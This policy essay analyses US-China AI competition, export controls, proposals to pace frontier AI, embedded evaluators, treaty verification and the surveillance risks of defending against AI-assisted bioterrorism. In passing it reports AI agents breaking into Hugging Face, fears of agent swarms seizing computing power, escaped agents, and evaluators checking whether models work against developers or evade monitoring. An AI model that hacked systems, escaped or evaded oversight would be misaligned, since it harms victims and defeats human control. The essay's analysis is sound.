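### If American companies use less computing power

The other scenario limits the resources companies can use to build models, such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

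A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year and progress depends on nothing else. A company that halves its computing power then reaches each level of capability later by

ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

The delay is short because computing power grows so quickly that the company is back to its old level in five months. It then advances as fast as before, but five months behind where it would have been.

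IFP's figures imply an even smaller loss. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth about 3.3 months. The table applies both rates to several measures, including OpenAI's new monitoring of its top training runs.

| Change in the use of computing power | Delay with fivefold yearly growth | Delay implied by IFP's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% goes to safety tests | 2 days | 1 day |
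| Monitoring adds 20% to the computing a run needs | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| A quarter goes to safety research | 2.1 months | 1.3 months |
| Computing power falls by half | 5.2 months | 3.3 months |
| Computing power falls by 90% | 17 months | 11 months |

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead. Anthropic cites a study that found tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's computing power. That advantage would amount to a lead of 11 months by IFP's figures, or 18 months with fivefold annual growth. The lower half of Anthropic's range looks reasonable, but a 24-month lead would require at least a 25-fold advantage.

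The calculation could be wrong in several ways. It assumes a one-time cut. If a rule instead slowed growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, American companies would lose another five months every year. A cut could also slow the experiments that lead to better methods, and that loss would grow as AI does more of the research. But slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to follow, which would slow them too.

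The most serious problem is that China could pool its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which a single Chinese national project has 10% of the world's AI computing power and the leading American company has 15–20%. Halving the American company's share would leave it level with China at best.

### Whether controls help China in the long run

Ding warns that export controls may push China to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains, which future controls could not affect. He thinks this matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power. In that case, denying China chips now would give the United States a lead too early and reduce its leverage over China later.

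Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chip industry will challenge the American lead. Selling China more chips might not prevent the danger Ding describes, since Beijing was holding back H200 imports to protect its own chipmakers. Still, the latest controls seem to be speeding up the shift to Chinese chips. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, and DeepSeek and Zhipu are already working with Huawei. Chan told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but that China's AI industry may become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

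Amodei's plan therefore works best if powerful AI arrives soon. Someone who expects it in the late 2030s has much less reason to want the strictest possible controls today.

### Whether every month counts

While he was Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts." But many precautions would take far less than a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the safety rules under discussion mostly ask companies to publish a policy, protect whistleblowers and test for a few catastrophic abilities, which costs very little compared with a training run. Even OpenAI's monitoring would cause a delay of only weeks.

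Chip sales also shorten the American lead. By IFP's figures, doubling China's computing power would cut it by more than three months. Yet Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and the New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. He says ethics officials approved this. His position would be consistent if he believed that sales keep China dependent on American technology, but then he would be accepting a shorter lead now for an advantage later, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every month counts.

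### How many months safety would take

Nobody seems to have a defensible estimate. Amodei has suggested both six months and a year or two, without showing how he arrived at either. In Gan's model, companies take 51 months longer under a common safety rule than in a race, but the inputs are illustrative. Developers can estimate how long a particular test or security upgrade will take, but not how long alignment will take, because nobody knows which problems remain or whether more time would solve them.

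With a lead of eight or nine months, the United States could adopt the quicker measures in the table, perhaps add a few months of testing, and still stay ahead. Amodei's extra year would put it behind unless China slowed down too. Even if China could no longer follow American companies, a year's delay would use up nearly all of the lead.

A longer lead probably wouldn't bring more caution, either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China depends less on measured capability than on other supposed advantages, such as its electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips it cannot turn that into a lead in AI. If Americans treat each such advantage as a reason to hurry, they can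 always argue that the United States must get further ahead before it slows down.

Recent history supports Qian. For most of 2025, when the UK institute put the gap at six to ten months, the US government was promising to win the race and showed no sign of planning to give up any of its lead for the sake of caution. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the gap looked smaller, Sacks warned against slowing US AI development with excessive regulation. Letting AI do more of the work of building its successors could lengthen the lead, but that is one of the things a pacing plan would limit.

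Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and warns that tighter chip controls will make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Congress could answer some of these doubts by deciding in advance how large a lead would trigger longer testing, and who would measure it. Without such a commitment, China would have little reason to believe that the United States wanted a larger lead for safety.

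## Can rival companies and rival states slow down together?

If all rivals slowed down together, none would fall behind, but each would have to know that the others were keeping their word. Amodei dismissed the idea in January 2026 and was campaigning for a version of it by September.

### How Amodei changed his mind

In January he objected that nobody could make autocracies slow down too. His company sounded more hopeful in June, when it published *When AI Builds Itself*. The report warned that within two years AI might be able to design and train its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and proposed that the leading laboratories slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a sceptical Chinese analysis, points out that laboratories in several countries would have to act at the same time, and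 that each would need a way to check on the others. Five days after publishing the report, Anthropic released a new model.

Amodei's own essay that month was mostly about cooperation among allied countries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his plan as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to separate itself from autocracies.

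In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" AI. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which opposes the letter.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

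He also now knew what people could do with the extra time, a question that had put him off the idea in 2023. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
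2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Both of Amodei's reasons are about how dangerous AI has become. They do not address his January objection, because greater danger does not make a deal with China easier to enforce. He gets around the problem by starting with American companies, which one government can regulate, and leaving China until last.

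In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He still wants to keep export controls and stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he still thinks AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That is a fair request, because better inspection could make a pause feasible but would not persuade someone who thinks a pause is undesirable in itself.

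### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

The November essay sets out five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, usefully summarizes the first two. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use.

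The other three principles are embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation of its AI and must then wait 90 days before starting work on the next. Each generation would take nine months. If AI later cut the building time to one month, each generation would take four months with the wait, and the company would produce three generations a year instead of twelve. The rule would therefore matter most once AI was doing much of the research. It would not limit how much more capable each generation was, and a company that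 kept working with its older models during the wait would lose less time.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls the waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The example supports him, because three generations a year would be faster than the company's original pace of two.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for the safety thresholds, which only work if someone can measure whether a company has met them.

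Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that obey it to remain open to negligence lawsuits. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, likes many of these proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent.

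Amodei has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on the essay and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. That would be a much better test of the company's intentions than another essay.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American competition law is a problem for any private deal to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, they would harm their customers much as a cartel does. Customers would have to wait for better products, and neither company would risk losing them to the other.

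A safety motive might not protect such a deal from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Rival companies have more freedom to agree on how to test a product than on when to sell it.

A law that applies to every company avoids most of the difficulty, because companies obeying the same rule have not made a deal with one another. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his view that regulating all the American frontier companies would be most effective, because it would include the unwilling ones.

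The magazine still calls the result a cartel, because large companies can afford to comply with expensive rules and new ones cannot. Congress could exempt companies that use too little computing power to build a frontier model. That would protect most start-ups, but not a new company trying to compete with Anthropic directly.

President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work.

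The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four promises limits how fast a company builds. The accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Much of its text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

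### Have the evaluators received the access they were promised?

If companies agree to slow down, somebody has to check that they have. A competitor cannot do this without seeing trade secrets. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, could read its training plans and report whether it was keeping its promise, without publishing the plans.

Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Negotiating the terms was harder, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the deal Anthropic then made with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other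 organisations on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Short pilots, such as six people from Apollo Research for four months and a six-week study by Transluce |
| Access | Office space, company computers and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Models, data and staff that OpenAI selects for each study, with no access to its internal chat |
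| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | Each study has an agreed scope, and OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

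METR may say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise. The ban on seeing a model's architecture is the most important gap, because the architecture can affect whether people are able to read the model's reasoning. The company has reason for caution, since a leak of the design would help its competitors. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

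OpenAI has not given its assessors the access Altman promised. The pilot studies could still be valuable. Apollo, for example, will check whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened inside OpenAI, and whether the company's monitoring would catch it. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. If OpenAI promised to slow down, the pilots would not show whether it had done so.

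OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are afraid to speak.

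### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf argues that companies should not set the pace. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and that banks fear large fines. Without that threat, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

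He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will come from people with a stake in the company.

METR has addressed part of this concern by raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a better example of what Karpf fears. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such arrangements. The article says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, while The American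 Conservative describes the $1 billion as a payment to Accenture.

Amodei has asked for laws that would bind every American frontier company, and wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf therefore goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. But Karpf is right about the present arrangement, because Anthropic can throw METR out whenever it likes and no regulator would punish it for doing so.

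### What one country could check in another

A deal with China would be harder, because neither government can pass laws that bind the other. Each would need to check for itself whether the other was cheating, and some parts of AI development are much easier to see than others.

| What a deal might limit | How the other side could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Count what the few advanced factories make and where the chips go | Smuggle chips or hide an old stockpile |
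| Large data centres | Look for construction, power lines and cooling equipment from space, then visit | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Large training runs | Inspect computer records and repeat a sample of the calculations | Disguise training as ordinary work for customers |
| Better algorithms | Interview staff and rely on informers | Carry on the research in private |
| Secret projects | Compare chip records with known data centres, and use spies | Hide the work at a military site |

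The Dossier argues that a deal would be unverifiable because AI gives off no gases that a satellite could detect. But the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and have to get rid of the heat, so they are hard to hide. It is harder to find out what is happening inside. From above, a building used to train a new model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go in, and each country would worry that they were there to steal secrets.

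Military use of AI would make a joint slowdown even harder to verify. Fudan University's analysis notes that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense arranged for eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine those networks, and China's army would presumably be just as reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

Anthropic has pointed to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a sign that rivals can verify a deal. Under that treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The Fudan analysis replies that missiles change slowly, whereas AI could go through several generations before negotiators had finished. It also says that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, so a deal could never cover them all.

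That last objection is weaker than it looks, because most of those groups cannot afford enough chips to build a frontier model, so a deal could ignore them at first. Ignoring them would get harder over time as better methods reduced the number of chips a developer needs. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Two years after a cap came into force, a developer with a ninth of the permitted computing power could match the best model the cap originally allowed, and one using the full amount could build a model that would once have taken nine times the limit. A deal would have to keep lowering its cap or also restrict research, which is the activity inspectors are least able to see.

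Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, disagrees with Amodei's January claim that there was no way to enforce a slowdown. He thinks slowing AI at a critical moment would be substantially harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, but still possible. Each side could destroy a large share of its computing power, an option he considers very easy to enforce. Inspectors could watch the chips being crushed and would not need to know how anyone had planned to use them.

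The two sides would still have to agree on how much computing power each could keep. If the top American companies have 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, and each side destroys half, the ratio stays at 16 to 1. Washington might accept that, but Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. An equal limit for both countries would eliminate the American advantage in chips. Each government would also need to know how many chips the other had at the start, and official records probably leave out smuggled chips.

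Greenblatt does not expect governments to have the political will for such a deal now. He also thinks Amodei makes a deal less likely by implying that democracies should use AI to undermine authoritarian governments instead of offering them a share of the benefits. A government that expects its rival to use AI to overthrow it has a strong reason to cheat.

### What a cheat would gain

No inspection system catches everything, so whether a slowdown agreement holds depends largely on how much a country could gain by cheating before its rival noticed. Suppose both countries agree to advance at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed. After six months, it has gained three months on the other. If its rival then finds out and speeds up too, the gain stops growing. A three-month gain might not be worth losing the deal, especially if the cheat can use only the chips it can hide.

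If AI had made research ten times faster, a three-month violation would gain the cheat two and a half years of progress at today's rate, and the rival would have no more time to notice it than it would today. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that companies can sustain a joint slowdown only if they learn about each other's progress quickly enough.

Once AI does most of the research, inspectors might have to find a violation within weeks, which is a good reason to negotiate early. Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement could also help with China, if both countries adopted it, by reducing what either could gain from cheating.

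A government in a trust dilemma fears losing control of its own AI, so it is also less tempted to cheat than one that thinks the danger is imaginary.

### Would a deal bind only the United States?

The Dossier calls a pacing agreement with China "unilateral technological disarmament" and compares it to the Paris climate agreement, in which the United States promised quick cuts in its emissions while China's could keep rising until about 2030. It also argues that fear of AI has not spread in China as it has in America, so Beijing would sign and keep developing AI as before.

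An AI deal would not have to resemble the Paris climate agreement, which let each country choose its own target and included no penalty for missing it. It could set the same rules for the United States and China and let either withdraw as soon as it found the other breaking them. The United States would then be bound only as long as China appeared to comply.

The argument about fear is much stronger. If Chinese leaders do not believe that AI could escape their control, they would see a slowdown mainly as a favour to the country that is ahead. The American lead makes this worse, because an agreement that stopped both countries where they are would leave China permanently behind. Beijing might therefore want chips or shared technology in return, but Amodei wants to keep denying China chips.

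The official reactions were not encouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Both governments treated AI as a contest, though each blamed the other for it.

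### The case for stopping altogether

Some people think a slower race would still end in disaster. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar said. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive regulations.

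The bill would bind only the United States, so it is open to the usual objection about China. A treaty could extend the ban to other countries. Such a ban would have some advantages over pacing, which requires someone to decide how much safety work is enough for each new model. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can judge this reliably, any approved pace is partly a guess. A ban on large training runs would also be simpler to inspect, because inspectors would not have to judge whether a run was safe when every large run would break the treaty.

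A halt would be far harder on the countries that sign it, though. While the ban lasted, they would give up the medicines and economic growth that more advanced AI might bring. They would also have to maintain it as better methods made a forbidden model cheaper to build every year. A temporary halt would also raise Amodei's old question of what to do with the time, since researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from the models they already had.

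People who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone should still prefer a halt, even one that is hard to enforce. For people who put the risk at a few per cent, the benefits lost in a halt matter more, so pacing looks better. Better inspection could make both options more practical, but it would not settle this disagreement.

### Talks and bills in December 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. The reporting channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI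 agent for an attack by the other. It does not limit what either side can build, but officials who have dealt with a few incidents together may find it easier to discuss inspections.

The accord is still voluntary, and Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a hearing for both the Sanders–Casar ban and a bill based on Amodei's principles. Trump could veto either one, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Amodei is also asking for three bills on chips: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. These are more likely to attract Republicans who want to beat China, but they would hold back China's companies, not America's.

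The training run that Anthropic delayed is now due to start in January, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The company also released two frontier models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

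## How can defences against AI-assisted terrorism erode civil liberties?

A treaty with China could limit what governments and companies build, but it would not stop people from using a model already on sale to plan mass murder. Police rarely know in advance who these people are, so a government that fears an attack may want to watch the whole population. Amodei worries that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, and that an overreaction to it could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

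### Who might attack

Killing on that scale takes both skill and the wish to do it, and few people have had both. Amodei suspects that people with the skill rarely have the wish, because anyone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but it failed to make a biological weapon even though a senior member had trained in virology. Amodei fears that AI could guide an unskilled person through such work over weeks or months, much as support staff talk a customer through repairing a computer.

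He admits that many violent people might not attempt a biological attack, because it would take months of patience, might infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular victims. But some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and one successful attack could be enough.

Most of the publicly known cases involve people with training. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that the company banned their accounts. In one case, the researchers planned to adapt a bird flu virus to spread more easily among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so no one can infer a motive from the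 request alone. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says AI in such cases amplifies expertise that people already have.

Indian police investigated a doctor and others in 2025 over an alleged plot to make the poison ricin. The suspects had consulted chatbots, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

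### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

The best evidence on unskilled people comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block content about dangerous biology.

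Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That is reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial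 fits a doubling better than a tripling, at least for beginners.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. But a real attacker might also use AI better. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

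AI helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work takes manual skill that nobody can learn from text. Another is that the models in the laboratory trial gave bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often been wrong, which models from 2026 are less often. If bad advice was holding people back, the trial is a poor guide to how much newer models would help.

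Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that a lack of laboratory experience was never a dependable protection. All three studies involve SecureBio, which may be inclined to take biological risks seriously. A repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models would do more to settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one.

AI companies have become more worried as their models have improved. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a technical degree outside biology through the entire process of making a bioweapon. Anthropic's tests were still inconclusive a month later. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few scientists consider the existing precautions sufficient. The evidence is strong enough to justify safeguards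 with few drawbacks, but it does not show that an attack is likely or that a government must watch everyone to prevent one.

### Why a search for a few people affects so many

Police normally start with a crime or a suspect, but someone planning a first attack alone may have no criminal record or accomplices to lead police to them. To find such people, police could have software examine everybody's messages, purchases and searches for signs of a plot.

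Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 300 plotters, and its software correctly flags 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter. Spending ten hours checking each flagged person would occupy about 1,700 officers for a year.

The table shows two ways to improve these results. In the last row, the software checks only the customers of a sensitive product, 30 of whom are plotters.

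| Whom the software checks | False alarm rate | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million people | 0.1% | 297 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 million people | 0.0001% | 297 | 300 | 50% |
| 100,000 customers | 0.1% | 30 | 100 | 23% |

A false alarm rate of one in a million would be extraordinarily low for software used to guess people's intentions. Checking fewer people is more realistic, but it misses plotters who never buy the product.

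Even the first row is optimistic, because software learns to recognise fraud from millions of past examples and there are hardly any past biological attacks to learn from. Software that looks for terrorists would also be more likely to wrongly flag virologists, crime writers and members of any group that the authorities already distrusted.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known philosophical argument for surveillance on this scale. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed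 those materials, and somebody would eventually have used the bomb.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that are highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate.
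- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out other defences. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery. Controlling materials works only if they are rare, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves catching attackers while they prepare. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

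Bostrom also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious, because such a system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. A government might therefore build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on. He suggests designing the system so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties.

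Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question and does not judge whether surveillance would be worth its dangers. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claims that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of surveillance, and that people debating surveillance usually overlook this.

Such a system would have to be very accurate. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment, which is more than 300 people in a country of 300 million. Software that caught 99% of them would still miss at least three, each of whom could destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but the software in the base-rate example flags about a thousand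 innocent people per plotter.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development need not continue regardless. The first point does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which requires only a few attackers. The second is more promising. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers chart how technologies lead to one another, so that governments can identify and restrict dangerous ones before anyone builds them. That would involve less spying than watching everyone, although a good map of dangerous technologies would also help terrorists.

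Ćirković also worries that surveillance could create more attackers. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is thin evidence, but the idea is reasonable. How much it matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If a system stopped 99% of attackers, repression would have to multiply their number by a hundred to cancel the benefit. If it stopped only 20%, a 25% increase would cancel it.

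### What happened to the powers created after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tried a form of mass surveillance. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed that October, let the FBI demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a secret court accepted that Section 215 covered nearly all Americans' telephone records, because investigators might later need to search any of them. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected the numbers people called and the time and length of each call, but not what they said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013.

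The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, explained how quickly a search could spread. An analyst could start with one suspicious phone number and look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 new contacts, one search would take in more than 420,000 numbers.

In its January 2014 report, the board could not identify any investigation of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the board's five members wanted to end the programme, and the other two would have kept it with more safeguards. A precaution can be worthwhile even if it has not yet stopped anything, but that is a weak defence of a programme that had collected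 almost everyone's records for seven years.

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Telephone companies then kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to search them for particular numbers. The agency stopped using this narrower system in 2019, and Section 215 expired in 2020.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has lasted longer. Congress passed it in 2008 to legalise a wiretapping programme begun after the 2001 attacks, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Agencies use it to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. They also collect messages Americans exchange with those foreigners, and can search for them later.

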